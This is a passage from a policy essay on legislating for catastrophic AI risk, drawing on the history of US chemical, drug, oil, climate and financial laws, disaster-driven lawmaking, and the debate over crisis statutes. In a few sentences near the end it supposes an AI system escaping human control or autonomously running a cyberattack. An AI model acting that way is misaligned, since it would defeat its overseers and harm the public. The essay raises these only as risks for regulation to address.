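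The most ambitious attempt concerned asbestos, which causes cancer. After spending ten years building its case, EPA banned most products containing asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. The statute told EPA to control unreasonable risks by the "least burdensome" means, and the court held that the agency had not properly examined the alternatives to a ban or compared their costs. The ruling left EPA with little hope of restricting chemicals it knew less about, and it completed no further restriction of an existing chemical under that section until Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The ruling would also have made a ban on MTBE hard to defend.

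The Conservation Foundation's model act also relied on the idea of unreasonable risk. It included language meant to prevent rigid cost-benefit tests, but a hostile court might still have read the standard narrowly. Under a single statute, such a ruling could have weakened protection of air, water and land at the same time. The 1991 decision left the Clean Air Act untouched, which is an advantage of having separate laws.

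The 2016 reform passed the House by 403 votes to 12. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement, told EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. Manufacturers supported it partly because states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own, and the law limited the states' power to do so. In 2024, 33 years after the court's decision, EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

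### The deadlock after 1990

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 were the last great expansion of American pollution law. Congress has since passed a few important measures, including a drinking water law in 1996 and the chemicals reform, but no comprehensive law on climate change.

Congress came closest to passing a broad climate law in June 2009, when the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill of more than 1,400 pages. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions, lowering them to 83 per cent below their 2005 level by 2050, and let companies trade permits to emit. It would also have set rules for electricity suppliers and buildings. In return, it would have suspended state trading schemes for several years and stopped EPA from using parts of the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases. Senate leaders gave up on their version in July 2010. Democrats and their allies held 59 seats, one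 short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and several senators from states that produced coal or oil opposed a cap.

EPA kept its old powers because the bill failed. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant, although Congress gave them little thought in 1970. In 2009 EPA formally found that they endanger health and welfare, which required it to regulate emissions from new cars. The broad definition thus gave the law some protection against policy drift.

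The protection had limits. In 2015 EPA issued a plan to move electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and ruled in 2022 that Congress had not clearly given the agency such broad power. By 2019, emissions from power stations had already fallen as far as the plan required, mainly because gas and renewable energy had become cheap. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding, along with the greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, which depended on it. Opponents challenged the repeal in court.

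In August 2022 Democrats tried subsidies, passing about $370 billion of support for clean energy as a budget measure to avoid a filibuster. The vice president broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Three years later Republicans used the same procedure, and another tie-breaking vote, to repeal much of that support. Their law ended tax credits for electric cars after September 2025. Wind and solar projects that begin construction after July 4, 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for credits, while credits for nuclear power and energy storage mostly remain.

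A much narrower climate law has lasted better. In December 2020, as part of an omnibus spending act, Congress ordered an 85 per cent cut over 15 years in hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The measure had support from many legislators in both parties and from manufacturers, who backed it because they had developed substitutes. It is still in force in late 2026, while the United States has no general legal limit on carbon dioxide.

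### What breadth bought

A broad law is most useful where companies could move a danger out of a narrower law's reach. An AI statute that applied only when a developer released a model to the public would give developers a reason to keep their riskiest models for internal use, much as air pollution rules moved sulphur from the air to landfills. A rule that made it expensive to offer a model through a monitored service might encourage developers to publish the model's weights, after which nobody can monitor what users do. Legislators can also close these gaps with several narrow laws, but someone has to look for the gaps before the harm occurs.

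Broad scope did little to make officials act. The Clean Air Act was narrower than the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, but it accomplished far more because it set health standards and deadlines and let outsiders enforce them. If regulators did nothing, a factory without a Clean Water Act permit couldn't legally discharge its waste, whereas an untested chemical stayed on sale under the Toxic Substances Control Act. An AI law that let every existing model remain available until a regulator proved it dangerous would repeat that mistake, however many risks it listed.

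The deadlock after 1990 also preserved the laws Congress had already passed. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House voted to weaken the Clean Water Act, but the Senate did not pass the bill. The same obstacles helped keep a failing chemicals law in place for 40 years. Drafters of an AI law would therefore need to take particular care with the rules on who must prove what.

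## When have disasters led to broad laws, and when have they not?

For about 14 years, bills on oil pollution failed in Congress. Then in March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, and in August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. Many people expect a broad law on AI to come about in the same way. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But anyone who looks for a disaster behind each statute will usually find one, and will miss the disasters that no statute followed.

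### Birkland's focusing events

The standard account of how disasters influence lawmaking comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) and an article he published a year later. Birkland defined a potential focusing event by five features. It is sudden, it is fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public also learns of it at almost the same moment as policymakers, so the specialists who normally control the subject can't explain it away before the public hears about it. Harm that builds up slowly, like the "accumulative risk" that Kasirzadeh describes, doesn't fit the definition.

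Birkland called these events "potential" because many of them change nothing. He studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured attention through *New York Times* coverage and congressional testimony, and classified the testimony by witness and topic.

The debates that followed disasters differed across the four fields, mostly because different groups were ready to respond in each. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers asked for research and better building standards. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so witnesses talked mainly about relief for the victims. Environmental groups used the *Exxon Valdez* spill to attack existing policy, which oil companies found hard to defend. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power mobilised, and Congress heard extensive arguments without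 resolving the dispute.

In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether governments learn from disasters as well as react to them. He found more learning about earthquakes and aviation security than about hurricanes. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, likewise concludes that their effects vary over time and across policy fields.

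### A test across 85 countries

Most research on disasters and policy covers only one or a few cases. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether disasters lead to policy change, using data from 85 countries. Under a 2005 United Nations agreement, governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk, such as running early warning systems. The researchers measured policy change by subtracting each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

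The study then counted each country's natural disasters in 2007–2011, along with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. It divided each figure by the country's long-term average, because an ordinary year in one country would be an exceptionally bad one in another. Australia, for example, had 21 deaths from storms and floods, almost three times its usual level, while Canada had 15, less than half its usual level. Policy hardly changed in either country, with Australia's score staying the same and Canada's changing by 0.05.

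About three-quarters of the countries reported better policy in the second period, but those with unusually bad disasters did not improve more than the rest. The correlation between unusually bad disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative. The result was the same with baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and after allowing for national income, starting scores and the type of disaster. Some countries with similar experiences reported very different changes in policy. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their averages, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement in the sample and Japan reported none.

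Japan's score also shows a weakness in the measure. The disasters there included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and in 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, a large change that the 22 activities barely cover. Even moving from 2 to 5 on one activity would raise a country's overall score by less than 0.2. Officials also graded their own governments. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that worse disasters generally bring better policy, but weak evidence on whether an exceptional disaster can lead to an exceptional law.

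Corporate scandals may differ from natural disasters. A study of corporate scandals and regulation from 1800 to 2015, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, found that waves of scandal tended to precede waves of regulation. Scandals also followed earlier reforms. One reason for the difference could be that a legislature can ban the conduct behind a scandal but not the cause of a natural disaster. An AI disaster would resemble a corporate scandal in this respect, because a company would have trained the model.

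### Nine American cases

The table compares six American disasters that a major statute followed with three that produced much less.

| Disaster | Harm | Bill before the disaster | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 105 deaths | Yes, since 1933 | 8 months | New law on food, drugs and cosmetics |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Thousands of babies with malformed limbs, nearly all abroad | Yes, since 1961 | 3 months from the main US news story | Proof that drugs work before sale |
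| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Thousands of deaths in India | Partly: state laws, and a Superfund renewal due in 1985 | 22 months | Public reporting of chemicals, emergency planning |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Yes, for about 14 years | 17 months | Double hulls, liability, response plans |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Two giant bankruptcies | Yes, before WorldCom | 8 months from Enron, 5 weeks from WorldCom | New regulator for auditors |
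| Financial crash, 2008 | Deepest US recession since the 1930s | No full draft | 22 months | Broad law on banks and consumer finance |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No clear effect on health | None of similar scope | No broad law | Agency rules, minor provisions on emergencies |
| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | 11 deaths, largest US marine oil spill | A leasing bill, later rewritten | No broad law | Agency reorganised, 2012 law on spending the fines |
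| East Palestine derailment, 2023 | Evacuation and chemical pollution, no deaths | No, but one within a month | No broad law | Senate committee vote only |

The scale of the harm is a poor predictor of how broad the resulting law will be. The thousands of deaths at Bhopal led mainly to a disclosure law, while about 105 deaths in 1937 led to a law giving the government authority over every new medicine sold in the country.

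### How poisoned medicine changed the 1938 drug law

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials act against adulterated and mislabelled goods once they were on sale. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced a bill to replace it. Officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written most of the bill, and Copeland later admitted he had not read all of it. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by David Cavers, a law professor who was one of the officials' outside advisers, describes the next five years in detail and calls them "a campaign of attrition".

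The bill had unusually well-placed opponents. Nearly every member of the House had food or drug businesses in their district, and newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Roosevelt approved of the effort but did little to help it. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that existing law did not stop. After Eleanor Roosevelt visited, a reporter called it a "Chamber of Horrors", according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018). National women's organisations did most of the campaigning for the bill.

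Opponents could probably have killed the bill. Cavers thought they held back because they feared that winning would backfire by convincing shoppers that the industry couldn't survive honest regulation. Instead, they tried to get a law weak enough to accept. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once. They also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had milder powers, to keep control of advertising. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on residues. In June 1936 the House rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died with that Congress. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House didn't act on it that year.

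In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug for streptococcal infections. Its staff dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and checked the mixture for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Animal tests or a search of the published literature would have revealed the danger, but no law required either. Seventy-one adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

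The FDA tracked down almost all that remained of the 240 gallons Massengill had distributed. Its only legal ground for doing so was that the product was misbranded, because an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one didn't. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal ground to act.

The deaths changed what was in the bill. Cavers concedes that the earlier versions might not have prevented the disaster, because none of them required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Within weeks Copeland introduced a separate bill that would have kept a new drug off the market until the Secretary of Agriculture found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman wrote a fuller version, which the House committee put into the main bill. The final law required a company to submit its safety evidence and allowed it to start selling after 60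 days unless the government objected. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how the FDA's role changed from confiscating bad drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

The deaths had much less influence on matters unrelated to untested medicines. In March 1938 Congress gave drug advertising to the FTC. In June the House passed the main bill with the apple growers' clause, although the Secretary of Agriculture had warned that the old law would be better than a new one with that clause. Negotiators from the two chambers then softened the clause, and Roosevelt signed the act on June 25.

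Sources disagree on how much the deaths improved the bill's chances of passing. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits the public outcry with driving the bill through Congress as well as reshaping it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) makes a more modest claim, that negotiators had resolved most of the arguments by 1937 and the deaths hastened the end of the process. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some law, and that the danger was always a feeble law. He was a drafter and admits his bias, but he had no obvious reason to play down the disaster. The evidence that the deaths changed the bill's content is much firmer, since none of the main earlier bills contains anything like the new-drug clause.

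If Congress had passed Copeland's bill in 1935, the country would have had a drug law two years before the poisonings, but without the most important provision of the law that eventually passed.

### Five more laws

The thalidomide disaster helped pass a drug law in 1962 that was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and his 1961 bill would also have required them to prove that their drugs worked. A Senate committee had weakened the bill by June 1962. The next month, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in Europe. By October, Congress had passed a strong bill without a dissenting vote. The 1938 drug law had already given Kelsey the power to keep thalidomide off the market, so the disaster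 did not reveal the gap that the new law filled. It gave Kefauver the votes for the proof of effectiveness he had already proposed, though he lost his provisions on patents and prices.

American legislators also acted after the Bhopal disaster in India, where gas escaped from a pesticide plant owned by a Union Carbide subsidiary. In August 1985 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it hard to argue that such accidents happened only abroad. Several states already had laws on the public's right to know about local chemicals, and Congress had to renew the Superfund clean-up law anyway. In 1986 it attached a national right-to-know law to the renewal, requiring companies to tell local planners what hazardous substances they held and to publish what they released. Congress did not require chemical plants to have programmes for preventing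 accidental releases until 1990.

The *Exxon Valdez* bill had been stuck mainly on preemption. The House wanted federal liability limits to replace state limits, and the Senate didn't. The spill made it very hard to argue for taking away a state's right to sue, so the final law let states impose stricter liability, and nobody in either chamber voted against it. A disaster can settle a dispute over preemption by weakening one side. A different disaster might strengthen the case for preemption, for example if people blamed the harm on confusion among state regulators.

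Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001, but its collapse alone was not enough to get a broad law passed. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, and a stricter one from Senator Paul Sarbanes came out of committee on June 18 with uncertain prospects. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0 on July 15, and President George W. Bush signed a law combining the two bills on July 30. The WorldCom scandal led to the law's passage partly because the bill was ready by then and partly because nobody could still describe Enron as an isolated case.

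The 2008 crash does not fit most generalisations about bills prepared before a disaster. Parts of the eventual law already existed as proposals, including Elizabeth Warren's 2007 idea for a consumer finance agency, but the Treasury published its full plan only in June 2009. By then, an election had given Democrats the presidency and large majorities in both chambers. They still took until July 2010 to pass the law, with the Senate approving the final text by 60 votes to 39. Because the crisis lasted for years, they had time to write a law from scratch, which they might not have had after a one-day accident.

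### Three disasters without a broad law

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for a time and then imposed long lists of new requirements on plants. President Carter's commission of inquiry recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single head, but Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chair more power. The industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons. Congress added some provisions on emergency planning to an NRC funding law. Before the accident, the main nuclear bill under discussion was meant to speed up licensing, so critics of the industry had no well-developed bill ready to propose.

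The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, and its well leaked for 87 days. In July the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill to remove the $75 million cap on an offshore operator's liability for economic damage. Senators from states that depended on drilling objected that smaller companies could not get insurance without a cap, and Senate leaders gave up within days. By then BP, which owned most of the well, had agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund. The Interior Department had halted deep-water drilling, started to break up the agency that oversaw offshore drilling, and begun writing stricter rules. Congress passed a law in 2012, but it mostly sent the pollution fines to the Gulf states.

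In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated, and officials burned off its cargo of vinyl chloride, a toxic gas. Within a month, Ohio's two senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican JD Vance, introduced a rail safety bill that would have required two-person crews and more sensors to detect overheating bearings. The crash had a clear cause, and the bill had sponsors from both parties and President Biden's support. A Senate committee approved it in May by 16 votes to 11, but the full Senate never voted on it and it lapsed in January 2025. Railways and many Republicans opposed the crew rule. Meanwhile, the EPA used the Superfund law to make the company clean up, and the railway regulator issued its own crew rule in 2024.

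The Equifax breach belongs with these three, since it led Congress to make credit freezes free and to do little else.

### Conditions that seem to help

Five conditions were more common where a broad law followed. None was present in every success and absent from every failure.

1. A drafted bill. Five of the six laws had at least a partial predecessor. Swenja Surminski and colleagues found something similar in New York City after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, where action depended heavily on earlier planning and on the capacity of the organisations involved. But Brown and Vance wrote their bill in weeks and still lost.

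2. A cause that people can understand and a law could address. Poison in a bottle is easier to legislate against than a dispute over reactor operators' training. The accepted cause need not be the true one. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and Congress passed aviation security measures within three months. Investigators later concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited.

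3. An organised group ready to push. Women's organisations did this in the 1930s and environmental groups in 1989. They also have to outlast the news coverage, because five of the six laws took about eight months or more, counting the 2002 law from Enron's bankruptcy.

4. An industry that wants a law or cannot block one. Food and drug companies feared for their reputation in 1938, and banks had just accepted public rescue in 2008. Oil producers in 2010 and railways in 2023 kept enough allies in the Senate to stop a bill.

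5. No quick remedy from the executive. Agencies acted under existing powers in all three failures, so legislators could say that somebody was dealing with the problem. The luck with the word "elixir" had the reverse effect, since it advertised how little power the FDA had. Rescues of banks in 2008, however, did not prevent a law in 2010.

An AI disaster could easily fail the second condition. If a terrorist group released an engineered virus, investigators might need years to establish whether a model had helped, and the model's developer could argue that the same information was in textbooks. A cyberattack that a model carried out on its own might leave clearer records. The fifth condition is also in doubt, because a president can quickly restrict a model without Congress, as the export control directive of June 2026 showed.

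Thalidomide and Bhopal are more encouraging for anyone who hopes to legislate before a catastrophe at home. An American official had prevented most of the harm thalidomide could have done in the United States, and nearly all the harm from Bhopal happened in India. Members of Congress still acted because they could imagine the same thing happening to their voters.

### How little nine cases can prove

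The evidence for these conditions is weak. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them, so nobody can tell which condition determined the outcome. Several conditions also tend to occur together. For example, an organised group often writes the bill, and an industry under attack often wants a quick executive fix to avoid legislation.

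The strength of the evidence that a prior bill helps can depend heavily on how a single case is classified. If five of the nine cases had a prior bill, and having one made no difference, the chance that all five would fall among the six successes is 6 in 126, or about 5 per cent. But a leasing bill was already before the House when the *Deepwater Horizon* exploded, and its sponsors turned it into their response to the spill. If that counts as a prior bill, six cases had one and five of those succeeded. A result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time. Even the 5 per cent figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the condition as a prediction made in advance, when it came from looking at these same cases.

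The choice of cases is also a problem, because all nine were famous and disasters that Congress ignored entirely are easy to forget. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. It led to an executive order and agency rules but no major chemical safety statute. That fits the fifth condition, but a determined critic could find cases that don't. Broad laws also pass without any disaster. Congress rewrote the failed chemicals law in 2016 after years of criticism and pressure from state laws, although no poisoning that summer had prompted it to act.

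## Are laws written after a crisis sound?

After a disaster, Congress usually writes laws in a hurry, before anyone fully understands what went wrong. Legal scholars have argued most about the results in finance, where the main dispute is between Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia. They disagree mainly about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron and WorldCom frauds, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 crash.

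### Romano against Coffee

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), Romano assumes that legislators want to be re-elected. When the press and the public demand action during a crisis, legislators therefore vote for a law before the causes are clear. Because there is no time to devise a remedy, Congress uses proposals that campaigners had been promoting for other purposes. The law is hard to change afterward because a repeal faces the same vetoes as any other bill.

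Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent theft, fraud and error in its accounts. The rule makes companies pay an outside auditor to check these controls. Congress copied it from a 1991 law on banks, and Romano complains that nobody analysed what it would cost other kinds of company. Dodd-Frank left far more to agencies. It required 400 rules and 87 studies, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano suspects that legislators like to delegate because they can take credit for a rule that works and blame the agency for one that doesn't.

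Romano therefore proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. A panel of outside experts would first judge each law against criteria written into that law. Congress would then have to vote on the panel's recommendation, so a committee couldn't block it.

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that the greater danger is that reform will be too weak. Investors are too scattered to organise, while the financial industry is compact and rich. Only a crisis makes the public angry enough for politicians to overcome this advantage. Once the anger fades, agencies write softer rules and enforce them less, and Congress eventually trims the statute. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". An expiry clause would force a new vote when industry had regained its strength. Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain flaws, but argues that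 officials usually fix the flaws quickly.

Romano answers that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby in quiet times, and that a vote in Congress attracts more attention than a technical rule. Romano also accuses Coffee of inconsistency for claiming both that agencies give in to industry and that they correct bad laws, but both claims can be true. An agency that gives in to industry will loosen rules that are too strict, along with good ones. It is unlikely to strengthen a law that is too weak, and a weak law is the worse mistake where the risk is catastrophic.

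The record only partly supports both scholars' view that crises are the main source of financial reform. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined 25 important banking statutes from 1927 to 2010. Ten passed during one of three crises or within two years of its end. Congress passed an important banking law about every two years during those periods, which cover 21 of the 84 years, and about every four years otherwise. The crisis laws contained more regulation, but Romano notes that this doesn't make them ill-judged. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, found that the crisis pattern fits securities laws well but banking laws much less, and advised reformers not to wait for a crisis.

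### What the audits cost and achieved

The cost of the internal-control audits is fairly easy to measure. The first auditing standard, issued in 2004, required long and detailed checks. In 2007 the new audit regulator replaced it with one that let auditors concentrate on the main risks. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that most companies in a government survey said the changes cut their costs by 25 per cent or more a year.

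Smaller companies are exempt. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, examined companies that outgrew the exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the first year and then levelled off. The sample was only 96 companies, which GAO does not treat as representative, and growing companies might have paid more for their audits anyway. Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that the audits may also reduce innovation at young companies.

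The benefits are much harder to measure. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and found that financial reports seemed to become more reliable after 2002, but the evidence that the law caused the improvement was weak. Its effect is hard to isolate because it reached most public companies within a few years, at about the same time as stock exchanges were tightening their own rules. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that nobody could yet say whether the law had done more good than harm.

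GAO also looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Of the 56 that were exempt from the audit, 73 per cent reported serious weaknesses in their controls, compared with 59 per cent of the 44 that had to have it. If the audits made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. The comparison also leaves out every company whose auditor caught a problem early enough to prevent an error.

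The exemption allowed a better test. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could postpone compliance, so Peter Iliev, in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), compared companies on either side of that line. They were similar in most other ways, so later differences between them probably came from the law. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance lowered the market value of small companies on balance. This is good evidence that the early rule left the owners of companies near the line worse off. It is weak evidence about companies the size of Enron, or about the rule after 2007. Share prices also don't reflect any public benefit from greater trust in company accounts generally.

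Officials corrected much of the problem without an expiry clause. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, kept postponing the audits for companies under $75 million until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a far wider exemption, which would release another 26.7 per cent of companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. But the companies still covered would account for 93.5 per cent of all publicly held shares by value, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

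### Tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 looks at first like a clear success. US Coast Guard records show that tankers spilled about 5 million gallons in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and less than 250,000 gallons in each of the next nine years.

But the law's best-known safety rule can't explain the sudden fall. The act required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a rock or another ship might pierce the outer hull without reaching the oil. It let owners retire their single-hulled ships in stages between 1995 and 2015, so very few could have been replaced by 1991. Owners may have become more careful at once because the act made them liable for much larger sums. Chance also matters a great deal, because one or two ships can account for most of the oil spilled in a decade.

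Spills were also becoming rarer worldwide before the act. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, an industry body, counted about 79 spills a year of more than 7 tonnes in the 1970s, 45 in the 1980s, 36 in the 1990s and 18 in the 2000s. Comparing American waters with the rest of the world doesn't isolate the law's effect either, because other countries adopted a double-hull rule in 1992, partly under American pressure.

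Comparing individual ships gives clearer evidence. In *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (2011), Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin used Coast Guard records of accidents from 2001 to 2008 to estimate that a double hull reduced the size of a spill by 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for barges. These estimates don't measure how many accidents the law prevented, or show that the rule was worth its cost. In 1996 the economists Scott Brown and Ian Savage calculated that double hulls would cost more than the damage they prevented.

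### How Dodd-Frank weakened

Dodd-Frank fits Coffee's account better than Sarbanes-Oxley does. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes how legislators and regulators had loosened Dodd-Frank within eight years.

| Subject | In the 2010 act | By mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks under the strictest supervision | Assets over $50 billion | Assets over $250 billion, with power to add banks over $100 billion |
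| Trading by banks for their own profit (the "Volcker Rule") | Banned, with exceptions | Banks under $10 billion exempt, looser tests proposed for others |
| Bonuses that reward excessive risk | Regulators to write rules | Two sets of draft rules, none adopted |

Some of this was sensible. Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low, though he suspects $250 billion is too high. He points out that Countrywide, the largest lender of risky American mortgages before the crash, fell between the two figures. The retreat on bonuses is harder to defend, because most observers thought bonuses had helped cause the crisis.

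Thomas Ferguson and colleagues studied House Democrats who had voted for Dodd-Frank and later voted to weaken it, and linked the switches to donations from the financial industry. Gelman (2017), in *Incentives matter congress wall street edition*, objected that the switchers may simply have been closer to the political centre. Ferguson replied that the study had accounted for how conservative each member was. That weakens the objection, but donors may also give to members they already expect to switch.

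Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, which put it among the banks Congress had deregulated. A Federal Reserve review found that looser rules and milder supervision had impeded oversight of the bank, which supports Coffee's argument. But the bank failed because rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and its depositors fled. The Federal Reserve's main stress tests at the time concentrated on a deep recession with falling rates, much like 2008, so even the original Dodd-Frank tests might have missed the problem.

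### Fear that feeds on itself

People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall an example. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this habit can turn one event into a national alarm. Suppose an AI model helps criminals shut down a hospital. People who know little about AI see that others are frightened and take this as evidence of danger. Some who doubt the danger keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. The alarm then looks more widely shared than it is, which brings more news coverage and persuades more people. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" try to start such cascades to advance their causes.

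One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on and around an old chemical dump. Alarm there in 1978 helped to produce the Superfund law, although they thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak. They accept that a cascade of alarm can also do good by forcing officials to deal with a real danger. People who judge dangers by memorable examples also neglect those that have none, such as an engineered pandemic, so the public may fear a disaster too little before it happens and too much afterwards.

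A cascade can also produce a law aimed at the last disaster instead of the most likely next one. Requiring double hulls on tankers did not make offshore wells safer, and the *Deepwater Horizon* well released at least twelve times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The 1990 act had set the liability cap that Congress failed to lift after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill. After an AI-run cyberattack, Congress might likewise write strict rules on hacking without addressing biological misuse or loss of control.

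Kuran and Sunstein suggest insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and giving the public an accessible database of scientific information on risks. Both measures might make a first response more accurate. But insulated officials could also ignore a justified alarm, and a database would help little with AI risks that experts disagree about.

### Keeping the speed and limiting the error

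Drafting a bill before a crisis gives experts time to test it, but this helps only if the bill suits the danger that arrives. Romano's complaint is partly about old proposals, such as the controls rule for banks, which was ready in 2002 and which Congress applied to companies it didn't suit. Drafters could prepare for several different AI disasters and, after each one, check which parts of their drafts still make sense.

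Delegated rulemaking worked for the audit standard in 2007, although Romano points out that pressure from Congress drove much of the change. It failed for bankers' bonuses because the agencies never finished the rules. Congress could reduce this risk by writing into the statute a strict default that applies until the agency issues its own rule. Courts can also block delegated rules. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' power to nominate directors because the agency had analysed its costs and benefits poorly, even though Dodd-Frank had expressly authorised the rule.

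Expiry clauses have a longer record than Coffee's criticism suggests. Thirty-five states adopted them for their agencies in the late 1970s. Romano reports that the resulting reviews improved some agencies and abolished a few minor ones, although the evidence is mostly qualitative and several states dropped the reviews because they took too long. The federal regulator of futures trading also began with an expiry date, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it.

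But an expiry clause can end a protection that almost everyone wants to keep. One federal programme required chemical plants to guard against terrorists who might steal or release their stocks. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate and the programme lapsed within days. Romano suggests exempting renewal votes from the filibuster, but a president could still veto the renewal. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a compulsory review after which a programme would continue if Congress did nothing. That design is much safer for a law on catastrophic risk, because Congress must review the law but doesn't need a new majority to keep the protection.

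### When there is no later session

Romano and Coffee both assume that Congress will still be there to fix its mistakes, as it was after the frauds of 2002 and the crash of 2008. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control could kill so many people, or damage the government so badly, that no later session could correct the law. Even a smaller catastrophe would not be a recoverable error if it killed millions, because a law passed afterwards could at best prevent another.

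Legislators therefore have reason to act on near misses, disasters abroad and test results, even though these give less information than a catastrophe would. Starting with strict rules, as the National Institutes of Health did for recombinant DNA research, also looks practical, since Congress and regulators managed to loosen both financial statutes.

Strict rules can still create dangers. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that nobody can be cautious about everything, because each precaution brings some other risk. For example, a hasty ban on models that find software flaws might stop defenders from finding and repairing them while foreign attackers kept using such models. If those attackers then caused a catastrophe, Congress could not undo the damage by loosening the ban.

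## Which catastrophic risks do today's narrow AI laws cover, and which do they miss?

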